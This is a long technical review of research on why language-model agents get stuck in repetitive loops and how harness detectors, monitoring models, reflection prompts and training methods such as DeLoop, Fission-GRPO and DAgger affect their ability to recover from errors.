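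Repeated digits were common in every type of model, but repeated statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. Switching reasoning on made repeated statements more common in all six pairs of commercial models and settings, though they remained very rare in Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These problems are unusual. On a set of 30 competition problems, no model repeated itself in more than three.

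The first three models in the table all come from Qwen2.5-32B, and the one that learned by imitation repeated statements about six times as often as the one trained with reinforcement learning. The Phi-4 pair is closer to a direct test, because the "plus" version is the same model after further reinforcement learning. The two repeated themselves about equally often, in 41.2% and 41.9% of cases overall. Reinforcement learning therefore does not seem to be the main cause of the repetition, but it also did not reduce it in the Phi-4 pair.

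*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found more repetition in models that had learned by imitation. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeated itself in 30% of its answers to competition problems, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the model it had learned from. If the small model had learned the larger one's behaviour exactly, the rates would be equal, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect learning. Harder problems also caused more repetition, with rates of 51% in the hardest third and 13% in the easiest.

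Doubt can contribute to looping. Duan and colleagues found that "But", "Wait" and similar words, the kinds of words that von Recum and colleagues link to recovery, became unusually frequent just before a model started to repeat statements. Doubt probably helps only if the model has something different to try. In one answer that Pipis and colleagues examined, a small model made a mistake about divisibility by 11 and reached a contradiction. It started again, but repeated the mistake and reached the same contradiction several times without finding the cause.

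Pipis and colleagues propose a simple reason why a model might go back instead of forward. Suppose that in the training examples, the writer goes back to an earlier point with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the one correct step forward. If the model can't tell which of $n$ possible steps is correct, the best it can do is to divide the remaining probability equally among them. Going back is then the most likely single choice whenever

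$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, going back has a probability of 0.3, while each of the five possible steps forward has a probability of only 0.14. A model that always takes the most likely option will go back every time, even though the examples moved forward 70% of the time.

They tested this by training a small model from scratch to find its way through a simple network with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. When the model always took the option it rated most likely, it often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases. Picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

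Adding randomness to the model's choices breaks most of these loops, and most providers recommend it for reasoning models, but it doesn't teach the model the correct step. In a version of the network task where the training examples also explored wrong branches, the model's answers with randomness were still 2.7 times as long as necessary.

Another version used training examples in which all five branches were equally likely to be chosen and the path went back only after a wrong one. The model then tended to return to branches that had already failed, and without randomness it succeeded in 44% of cases. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training examples to slightly favour untried branches, the model succeeded every time and never entered the same branch twice.

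## What gets a stuck agent moving again?

A harness can detect and stop exact repetition with little computation, but this rarely helps the agent finish its task. Advice from a second model, or a structured diagnosis, can help weak agents a great deal but usually helps stronger ones less. Training can remove nearly all exact loops from a small model, but in the widest comparison of fixes, the small model then solved hardly any more tasks.

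### Limits and detectors in the harness

The simplest safeguard is a cap on the number of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 steps as an example. It also recommends checking whether the agent has made the same call several times recently and whether its state has stopped changing. A cap guarantees that a run ends, provided it limits the path that repeats, as Hou and colleagues point out. But a cap acts late. If an agent starts repeating a command at step 10, a cap of 50 lets it waste 40 steps, while OpenHands' rule of four identical actions and results flags it at step 13. A cap can also end a run that would have recovered, such as one where Gemini 2.0 Flash took more than 800 messages to detect that its goods had arrived.

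Detectors act sooner but can miss loops. The OpenHands detector compares the tool, the command and the reasoning the model wrote for each action, so it may not catch an agent that repeats a command but gives a new reason each time.

An agent can also be stuck on a question rather than an action, and a detector that compares only actions can miss this. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes an agent that had to find out why requests to an inventory service were slow. The agent could not tell whether the program was waiting for a database or busy with its own processing, and further searches of the logs did not settle it. At step 22, the study's monitoring method flagged that the question was still open and the agent's beliefs had barely changed, and it steered the agent away from similar searches and towards evidence that would separate the two explanations. The agent then looked at processor use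 and eventually submitted the correct diagnosis.

Once a detector fires, the harness can end the run, refuse the call or tell the model to try something else. OpenRouter can also run the next turn on a stronger model and then switch back to the cheaper one, with a limit on how often it does this.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a package of changes to an agent's harness. One was a detector that told the model to change its approach when it repeated a failing command or kept reading files without editing any. The package also shortened old tool results as the context filled up and corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands. With a context limit of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 72 of 169 software problems with the package and 43 without it. With a limit of 262,144 tokens, it solved 101 with the package and 102 without it. The detector was active at both limits, so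 most of the gain at the smaller one probably came from freeing space in the context. Lewis did not test the detector on its own.

### Advice from a second model

A fixed message such as "try a different approach" doesn't specify which approach to try. LivePlan, the system presented in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), uses rules to detect repeated actions and stalled phases of work, then has a language model write advice for the agent's situation. LivePlan raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 36.6% to 46.6%.

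LivePlan's rules still miss many failures. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, ran LivePlan with a coding agent on 300 software problems. The agent failed 152 of them, and in 35 of those no rule fired. In these 35 runs, the agent had changed the wrong part of the code, written a faulty fix or repaired only part of the problem. None of these mistakes produces a suspicious pattern of actions.

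Cadence is a monitor that uses a language model to read the agent's recent steps and its next proposed action, at first every five steps. If the run looks healthy, the harness carries out the action, adds some advice and lengthens the interval between checks by two steps. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the harness discards the action, gives the agent corrective advice, asks for a new action and resets the interval to five steps.

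The table shows the share of the 300 problems that each of two coding agents solved. Both agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5.2 wrote any model-written advice.

| Monitor | mini-swe-agent | Moatless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 24.0% |
| Rules with fixed messages | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| Rules with written advice (LivePlan) | 26.7% | 35.3% |
| Check by a model every 5 steps | 34.0% | 30.7% |
| Cadence | 42.3% | 39.7% |

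Part of Cadence's advantage came from stopping bad actions before they ran. When Wang and colleagues limited the monitor to giving advice, mini-swe-agent's success rate fell from 42.3% to 35.0%. Varying the interval between checks mainly reduced token use. Checking every three steps used more tokens and had a success rate of 45.7%, but the difference from 42.3% could be due to chance.

The results don't show how much of the gain came from getting the agent unstuck. GPT-5.2 could read both the problem and the agent's steps, so its advice may have contained hints about the solution that a weaker model would not have found. Using a stronger agent model worked better than adding a monitor. GPT-5-mini alone solved 48.3% of the problems, with about a third of the tokens that Gemini 2.5 Flash and its monitor used together. Adding Cadence to GPT-5-mini raised its success rate by only 4.7 points,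 to 53.0%.

### Prompts to reflect or replan

An agent can also advise itself. Most methods for this follow *Reflexion* (2023), in which the agent attempts a task and receives a score or a verdict of success or failure. It then writes a short account of what went wrong, and the harness adds the account to the context for the next attempt. The model itself does not change. Over 12 rounds, this raised success on the household tasks in ALFWorld by 22 percentage points over strong baselines. It also improved results by 20% on a set of research questions and by up to 11% on Python problems.

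Reflexion needs a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded and a chance to start over, and an agent stuck halfway through a real job may have neither. Without reliable feedback, self-review can do harm. Huang and colleagues found that models reviewing their own answers changed correct ones to wrong ones. Newer methods therefore use signs of trouble that appear during the run.

In *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*, Kadu and Krishnan have the agent make small revisions every three steps and score its progress. After five low scores in a row, the agent stops to diagnose the cause. Success on 134 ALFWorld tasks rose from 35.1% to 75.4% with Qwen3-8B and from 46.3% to 88.1% with GPT-5.

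These gains look larger than they are. With Qwen3-8B, a search method that explores several lines of action came within 2.7 points of the new method when given the same amount of computation, so most of the improvement may come from extra computation rather than from diagnosing at the right moment. The baselines were also low, which leaves more room for any method to help. In another study of 134 ALFWorld tasks, GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, solved 85.1% with an ordinary prompt that alternates reasoning and action, though the two studies used different prompts.

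*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a common reason agents get stuck, which is that an action can't work until something else has happened. The harness keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal on top. The model checks whether the current goal serves the task and whether it is possible yet. It does this when a goal becomes current, after a failure, and after any important change. If a required step is missing, the harness adds it to the top of the stack. If the goal doesn't serve the task, the harness drops it and returns to the goal below.

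After two failures in a row on the same goal, the model has to choose one of four diagnoses, and each leads to a fixed response:

- Missing prerequisite: add it as a new goal.
- Wrong plan: return to the goal below.
- Temporary fault: retry, up to a limit.
- Dead end: mark the path as failed and return to the goal below.

In one task, an agent had to settle the cost of a dinner through a payment app, but its calls failed because it had not logged in. An ordinary agent kept switching between unauthorised calls, malformed login attempts and searches of the documentation until it ran out of steps. An agent with the goal stack responded to the first refusal by adding login as a goal, and then completed the payments.

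Liu and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary agent and with free-form reflection, in which the model writes about its state and goal before each action. The table gives success rates on the 417 harder tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate by writing code.

| Model | Ordinary agent | Free-form reflection | Goal stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% | 13.2% | 30.7% |
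| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 28.5% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 48.7% | 60.0% |

Free-form reflection made two of the three models worse. The goal stack helped all three, but GPT-4o solved only about six more tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B, the goal stack doubled the tokens used per task, but tokens per solved task fell by more than 40% because the agent solved so many more tasks.

The stack was not enough without the diagnosis step. When Liu and colleagues removed that step, GPT-4o solved 39.3% of the easier AppWorld tasks, fewer than the 48.8% it solved as an ordinary agent. The method also changes only the plan, so returning to an earlier goal doesn't undo a payment the agent has already made. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) does the diagnosis earlier. It runs the agent on practice tasks, identifies the most common type of failure for each kind of task, and then allows only the remedies that suit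 that failure.

### Training on the agent's own loops

Gumaan's experiments changed what the model reads by rewriting the record of a failed call. Chen and colleagues turned to training, which changes how the model responds, after finding that better records were not enough. Qwen3-8B still looped in 52 to 63% of runs when the harness compressed the history into summaries that explicitly recorded past actions.

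Their method, DeLoop, takes its training examples from the agent's own runs:

1. Run the agent on practice tasks and flag every looping call with the exact test.
2. Look further along the same run for the first call that is different and is not itself a loop. If there is none, discard the example.
3. Go back to the history just before the looping call. Mark the looping call as the worse choice at that point and the later call as the better one.
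4. Train the model to prefer the better choice.

In the run where an agent kept searching a grid for the next unvisited server, marking the server as visited was a better choice than repeating the search. The agent eventually made a call to mark it, which allowed the search to move on.

The training method is direct preference optimisation. Let $x$ be the history, $y^+$ the better call and $y^-$ the looping one. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

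$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction is a call's current probability divided by its probability before training. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, here 0.05, sets how strongly a given change in probability affects the loss. When training starts, both fractions equal 1, so the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the better call becomes more probable relative to the looping one.

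During training, the better calls became more likely relative to the looping calls, even though both became less likely overall. The average log-probability of the looping calls fell by 92 nats, and that of the better calls fell by 7. The model learned to avoid the looping calls much more than it learned what to do instead. When Chen and colleagues tested it at 250 points where the original model had looped, it chose the looping call 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%, but it chose the recorded better call no more often than before. The big change was that it ended the task by submitting an answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%.

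The training still needs the looping calls. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only to imitate the better calls, it looped in 37.7% of runs, compared with 6.1% after the full method. The method needs no correct answers or task scores, and 83% of the 8,000 examples came from runs that failed. This makes examples easy to collect, but it also means a "better" call is known only to break the loop and may not help solve the task.

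### Fewer loops without more success

Chen and colleagues tested all three kinds of fix on the same 300 CodeGym tasks, with Qwen3-8B and a harness that compressed the history.

| Fix | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Refuse repeated calls | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| End the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Remind the model when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
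| Reflexion when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Add randomness to the model's choices | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| DeLoop with added examples from other tasks | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |

The duplicate blocker, in the second row, blocks a repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. Its loop rate was 46.7% when blocked calls are included. Counting only the calls that ran, it was 5.7%, slightly lower than DeLoop's. But in 71.3% of tasks the agent still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker and 13.6% with DeLoop. With the blocker, the agent took almost as many steps as before and used slightly more tokens, because the model still had to write out each call before the harness could block it.

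Blocking also has a drawback that the loop rate doesn't measure. In the original model's runs, about 30% of repeated calls returned something new, for example because the agent had changed the grid in the meantime. For those calls, the earlier result would be out of date.

The blocker, which acts outside the model, and DeLoop, which trains the model itself, each cut the number of runs with loops by about 90%, but the agent solved about a quarter of the tasks in every case. After DeLoop training, at least 68% of all runs failed without looping. Repetition was often a symptom of this model's failure to find a useful next step. Once it stopped repeating itself, it tended to submit a wrong answer sooner.

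An agent can also solve more tasks while still looping. With added randomness, the agent looped more often but solved slightly more tasks. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on examples from other kinds of task, it still looped in 55.3% of CodeGym runs but solved 31.3% of the tasks, more than after any other training in the study. With 300 tasks, differences of four to six points could partly be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that fewer loops lead to more solved tasks.

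DeLoop is still useful for saving steps. On the 164 tasks that the trained model answered within four steps on average, it succeeded in 30.1% of attempts and took an average of 2.7 steps. The original model had the same success rate on these tasks but took 13.0 steps.

Larger models did solve more tasks after the training, recovering most of the performance they had lost to compression. Qwen3-32B's loop rate fell to 12.9% and its success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, still below the 46.7% that the untrained model achieved with its full history.

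In four other environments, the version of Qwen3-8B trained on several kinds of task looped less, but its success rate rose by less than two points in two of them and fell by one or two points in the other two. On AppWorld, for example, its loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, and its success rate fell from 7.0% to 5.8%.

### Training on recovery from failed calls

Training can reward agents for correcting errors, rather than just for avoiding repetition, to help them complete more tasks. In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) damaged correct tool calls, for example by changing an argument, and had a language model write a realistic error message for each. They then used reinforcement learning to train small models to diagnose the fault and make the right call. On the multi-turn part of the tool-use benchmark BFCL, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 11.0% to 14.9% and Llama-3.1-8B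 from 5.1% to 7.1%.

Damaged calls may differ from the mistakes a model makes itself, and those mistakes change as the model learns. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that collects errors during training. It adds two stages to GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. The model first makes eight attempts as usual. When an attempt contains a wrong call, a second model writes an error message for it. The first model then makes several new attempts from that point, with the failed call and the message in its context, and training reinforces the attempts that best correct the mistake.

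Ordinary GRPO trains a model by comparing the scores of several attempts at the same task, so it provides no training signal when all the attempts score the same, as in the Echo Trap. Starting again after an error message makes a mix of successes and failures more likely, so there are more often differences in score to train on.

| Qwen3-8B | BFCL | Simulated shop customers | Simulated airline customers |
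|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.8% | 35.7% | 23.2% |
| After GRPO | 42.8% | 39.1% | 36.0% |
| After Fission-GRPO | 46.8% | 51.3% | 40.0% |

On BFCL, the share of tasks that the model completed after at least one error was 5.7 points higher with Fission-GRPO than with GRPO. The share it completed without any error rose by only 1.75 points, so most of the gain seems to come from better recovery. The 5.7-point difference is an imperfect comparison, though, because the two models did not make errors on the same tasks.

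When Zhang and colleagues gave both methods 432 updates, Fission-GRPO reached 46.8% and GRPO 41.8%, so more training can't explain the difference. Replacing all the error messages with one general message reduced Fission-GRPO's score to 44.0%, so the wording of the messages mattered too.

In one file-handling task, a file's path had become invalid. The untrained model repeated invalid commands until the run broke down, and the GRPO model invented an option that the listing command didn't have. The Fission-GRPO model searched for the file, found it and tried again.

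The training conditions were easier than real use. The model that wrote the error messages could see the correct call, although human reviewers judged that 96% of its messages did not reveal the answer. Every wrong call also produced an error message, including calls that a real tool might have accepted. The model being trained therefore practised correcting mistakes only after receiving an error message.

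## Is poor recovery a gap in the training data?

Poor recovery is partly due to a gap in the training data. Agents trained on examples of recovery detect more of their errors than agents trained on the same amount of flawless work. A stronger claim is that models can already correct their mistakes and only lack examples of doing so. The evidence supports this claim well for simple mistakes that researchers insert, but much less well for mistakes that models make themselves.

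### The hypothesis and its predictions

Developers usually teach a language model to answer users by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of example answers. The people who write or choose these examples prefer polished ones, so the examples seldom include a mistake and its correction. According to the data hypothesis, a model trained this way could correct many of its errors but rarely does, because its examples contained so few corrections.

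If this is right, several things should follow:

- A model will correct an error in someone else's text more often than the same error in its own.
- A few examples of correction will help far more than the same number of flawless examples, even if they are about a different subject.
- A simple cue at the right moment will produce corrections without any training.
- The improvement will extend to errors that the model makes itself.

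If models simply lack the knowledge, it should make little difference whose text contains the error, and a cue should not help.

### Learning only from good driving

The idea has an older parallel in robotics. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving system that learned only from correct driving. On a real car, it drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because its training data had no examples of getting back to the middle. Its developers fixed this by shifting the camera's position at random during training and teaching the system to steer back.

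Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why such a learner can do much worse than its error rate suggests. Suppose it chooses the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert encounters. If mistakes had no further effect, a run of $T$ steps would contain $T\varepsilon$ of them on average. But a mistake can take the learner into a situation that its examples never covered, where it may choose wrongly at every remaining step. A mistake at step $t$ can then lead to $T-t+1$ wrong steps, so the expected total is at most

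$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a 100-step run would contain 0.1 mistakes on average if no mistake led to others, and up to about 5 if mistakes did lead to others. Doubling the length of the run doubles the lower figure and roughly quadruples the higher one.

Ross and colleagues saw this in two video games. In a racing game, a program learned to steer by imitating a human driver, but more laps of good driving did not reduce how often it fell off the track. The laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The program imitating it often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because no example began from that position.

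In their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the learner acts, and the expert then says what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner trains again with these answers added to the earlier examples, and the cycle repeats. After 15 rounds, the racing program never fell off the track, and the Mario program learned to get unstuck.

This method limits the expected extra loss to about $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When an expert could quickly undo any mistake, $u$ is small and the limit grows in proportion to the run length $T$. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

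Language-model agents drift in a similar way. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied two models trained to fix software by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers converted the history of each run into numbers representing its content, then measured how far the imitators' histories were from Claude's at each turn. The distance rose sharply between turns 10 and 30 and kept growing after that. Claude's own runs stayed close to one another, so longer histories alone don't explain the growth. The measurement doesn't show how many failures the drift caused.

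### One error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct other people's errors more readily than their own. In one version of each test, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1" and "The answer is 3". In the other, the user asked only the question and the same wrong answer appeared as the start of the model's reply, which the model could then continue. The self-correction blind spot is

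$$B = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}$$

where $P_{\text{own}}$ and $P_{\text{user}}$ are the shares of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own reply and in the user's message. A value of 0 means that the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never corrects the error in its own reply. On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 65.2% of cases when the error was the user's and in 1.9% when it was its own, so $B$ is 0.97.

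Across 14 models without reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows their average success rates and the effect of adding "Wait" after the error.

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Own reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Missing knowledge can't explain the gap, because the same models corrected the same errors when they came from the user. The gap varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off corrected 0.4%. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

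The two versions also differ in where the error falls in the conversation. When the wrong answer is in the user's message, the model has to reply to it, but after completing its own answer, a model would normally stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position. A related study, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), found that presenting a claim as someone else's helped more than telling the model to distrust itself or repeating the claim within its reasoning. The study had only 30 cases per setting, and its method requires something else to locate the mistake first.

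### Examples of correction

Tsui then looked for corrections in the training data by counting words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained none of these words, and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the difference, because reasoning examples are much longer and "However" often doesn't mark a correction. Still, a median of zero fits the hypothesis.

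To test whether the data caused the blind spot, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average.

| Problems | Own error corrected, before / after | User's error corrected, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% / 61.9% | 79.7% / 67.8% |
| School maths | 1.9% / 36.3% | 65.2% / 55.6% |
| Harder maths | 2.0% / 23.2% | 18.1% / 29.5% |

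The 76.0% figure slightly overstates the improvement. In two of the three sets, the model became worse at correcting users' errors, and the formula counts that decline as a smaller blind spot. Most of the improvement is still real, because the model's correction rate for errors in its own replies rose by 21 to 48 percentage points.

More than 98% of the training examples were not about maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, so it probably learned a general habit. After a comparison without the error-correcting text, Tsui credited that text with a large share of the effect. Two Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on 600,000 reasoning examples showed a reduction of 84.1%, only slightly more than with the 5,306 examples.

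Adding "Wait" required no training and reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. It raised Phi-4's average success rate from 32.5% to 70.1%, almost matching the 70.7% of the model's reasoning version. However, every reply in the benchmark contains an error, so the model is always right to reconsider. The benchmark doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, as GPT-3.5 often did when Huang and colleagues asked it to review its work.

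### What differs inside the model

Tsui also looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model processes text, it represents each token by long lists of numbers called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the two versions of the test:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{\text{own}}^{(i)} - h_{\text{user}}^{(i)}\right)$$

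Here $h_{\text{own}}^{(i)}$ and $h_{\text{user}}^{(i)}$ are the activations for error $i$ in the model's reply and in the user's message, and $N$ is the number of errors. Tsui calls $d$ the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of $d$ while the model processes an error in its own reply makes the activations more like those for a user's error.

When Tsui subtracted three times $d$ from Llama's activations, its correction rate on school maths rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A change of the same size in a random direction left the rate at 1.9%. The same $d$, calculated from school maths problems, also raised Llama's rates on the other two sets. Changing the activations doesn't teach the model any arithmetic, so the result supports the view that Llama already had the ability to correct errors.

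The direction explains only part of the blind spot. Even at five times $d$, Llama corrected 31.4% of the school maths errors, less than half the rate at which it corrected users' errors. The word "Wait" hardly moved the activations along $d$, so it must work mainly in some other way, which Tsui did not identify.

### Errors that models make themselves

The evidence is much weaker for real errors. Tsui collected wrong answers that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had given on their own, then showed each model its own answers as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in 4.3 to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of problems. Leaving out the two hardest sources of maths problems raised the figures in one dataset to between 10.5 and 12.5%.

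Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of uncorrected errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. For the other 90% or so, the test can't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. But presenting the error as someone else's didn't help in those cases, so the blind spot can't be the main obstacle.

Researchers often insert errors into problems that the model can solve, whereas the model's own errors occur mostly in problems that are hard for it. The 64.5% is therefore weak evidence of how many real failures an agent would avoid if it treated its own work as it treats someone else's.

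### Practice on artificial errors

If poor recovery came only from a lack of examples, developers could fix it easily by inserting mistakes into correct work and adding the corrections. Wu and colleagues tried this with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4-by-4 Sudoku. In 20% of the training examples, a program replaced between one and four steps with wrong ones. It followed each wrong step with a fixed sentence admitting the mistake, then the correct step. The models learned to produce the admission and the correction but not the wrong step.

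They then cut off solutions just after the first error and let the trained models continue. Some errors came from the program, and others came from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Program's errors recognised | Model's errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

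The models did not always correct the errors they recognized. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the program's errors but only 40% of the model's. When it failed to correct a model's error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time. The training raised overall accuracy by less than five percentage points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about ten points in two models and not at all in the third.

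Unrealistic errors do not fully explain the drop in recognition. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues took 100 real errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors at the same point in each solution. The program reproduced between 95.3% and 99.0% of the real errors exactly. They did not report this check for Sudoku, where recognition fell furthest, so Gemma 3's drop in multiplication is the clearer evidence. Its recognition fell from 83% to 20%, even though the program reproduced 99.0% of its real errors.

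They conclude that a model's errors depend on their context in a way that randomly inserted errors do not. For example, a missed carry inserted at random will often be in a sum that the model can do, so the wrong digit looks out of place. When the model misses a carry itself, the wrong digit is the one it predicted. A model trained on inserted errors could do well in training by learning to flag unlikely steps, which would not help with its own mistakes.

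These models were tiny and the tasks narrow, so larger models may learn more from artificial errors. Still, the result limits what can be concluded from Tsui's. Tsui trained a model on corrections by reasoning models but tested it on errors that were already in place when it began to write. Tsui doesn't report whether the trained model caught more of its own errors, which is the prediction that matters most for agents. Kumar and colleagues found a similar split. Their model trained to imitate corrections became better at repairing another model's programs but worse at revising its own. Examples of correction may therefore teach a model to respond to a visible error without teaching it to find the errors it tends to make.

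### Tests in agents

Several studies from 2026 tested the hypothesis in agents. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven existing datasets for training agents to operate computers and phones. Four contained only flawless runs. Only one contained corrections, and each correction came immediately after an inserted error. But in the real failures they examined, an error typically became visible 17 steps after the agent made it.

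Hu and colleagues built a dataset of 8,577 recoveries. Each example starts with the history of a real failed run, including the steps after the error, and continues with a successful repair. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on this dataset and, for comparison, another on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. Each copy then took over failed runs by the original model, without any warning that something was wrong.

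| Training | Noticed the error | Tasks completed from a normal start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 24.5% |

This comparison is the best evidence for the data hypothesis in agents, because it kept the amount of training the same and changed only the kind of example. It isn't perfect, since the recoveries come from runs in which an agent had failed, so they may involve harder situations.

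Complete recovery remained rare even after training on recoveries. When the model took over immediately after the error, the training raised the share of tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts from 1.2% to 4.7%. When it took over at least 20 steps later, it completed none, with or without the training. Across six agents, runs that noticed the error still succeeded only 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for those that did not.

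Two other studies found that agents need recovery examples in particular. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), adding recovery examples without increasing the total amount of data raised success after an error from 12.1% to 22.1%. Examples in which the repair took at most five steps raised it to 20.7% on their own. In *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, leaving recovery examples out of training lowered the recovery rate from 65.5% to 39.1%.

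*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) also adapts DAgger to language models. A small model and a stronger teacher took turns at random choosing actions within a run. At every step, the teacher also supplied the action it would have chosen, and the small model learned from those. Qwen3-8B trained this way solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 23.4% after imitating the teacher's successful runs. Its choices stayed close to the teacher's with DAgger, but when it learned only from the teacher's runs, they moved closer at first and then drifted away as training continued.

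Lauffer and colleagues let the student start each run and had the expert take over at a random point. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 961 of these mixed runs and 961 ordinary expert runs solved 39.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The same model trained instead on 3,000 ordinary expert runs solved 36.0%. The difference is 15 of 500 problems, so part of it could be chance, but the mixed training used about a third fewer runs.

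The student's mistakes helped only as context. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the model to imitate the student's part of each run, the success rate of their best version fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, close to the 31.2% before any of this training. Success also fell, to 36.4%, when they left in the runs with long repetition, although these made up less than 4% of the mixed runs and had all ended in a working solution. Even in the best version, loops accounted for about half of the failures in which the agent never submitted a solution.

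Like Fission-GRPO, *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning in which the model practises on its own recent errors. ReTerm restarts the model from the states in which failed attempts ended. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Imitating recoveries by a stronger model | 25.8% |
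| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with restarts from its own failures | 34.8% |

The last two rows differ by about six tasks, so this is modest evidence that practice on its own failures helps the model. The prompt for each restart stated that the previous attempt had failed, so the model learned more about repairing errors than about noticing them. After most types of error, the trained model still recovered in at most 32% of cases. Xie and colleagues argue that hand-made errors differ too much from real ones, but they did not train a version on hand-made errors for comparison.

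*PivotOPD* (2026) made a more controlled comparison by replaying the same 72 decisive mistakes in household tasks with Qwen3-8B before and after training, eight times each. The training focused on turns where a teacher model had detected such a mistake, and recovery improved on most of the 72.

These agent studies are better evidence that training data contains too few recoveries than that models already know how to recover. In Li et al., Lauffer et al. and Xie et al., a stronger model supplied the good actions, so the student model may have learned new skills rather than used ones it already had.

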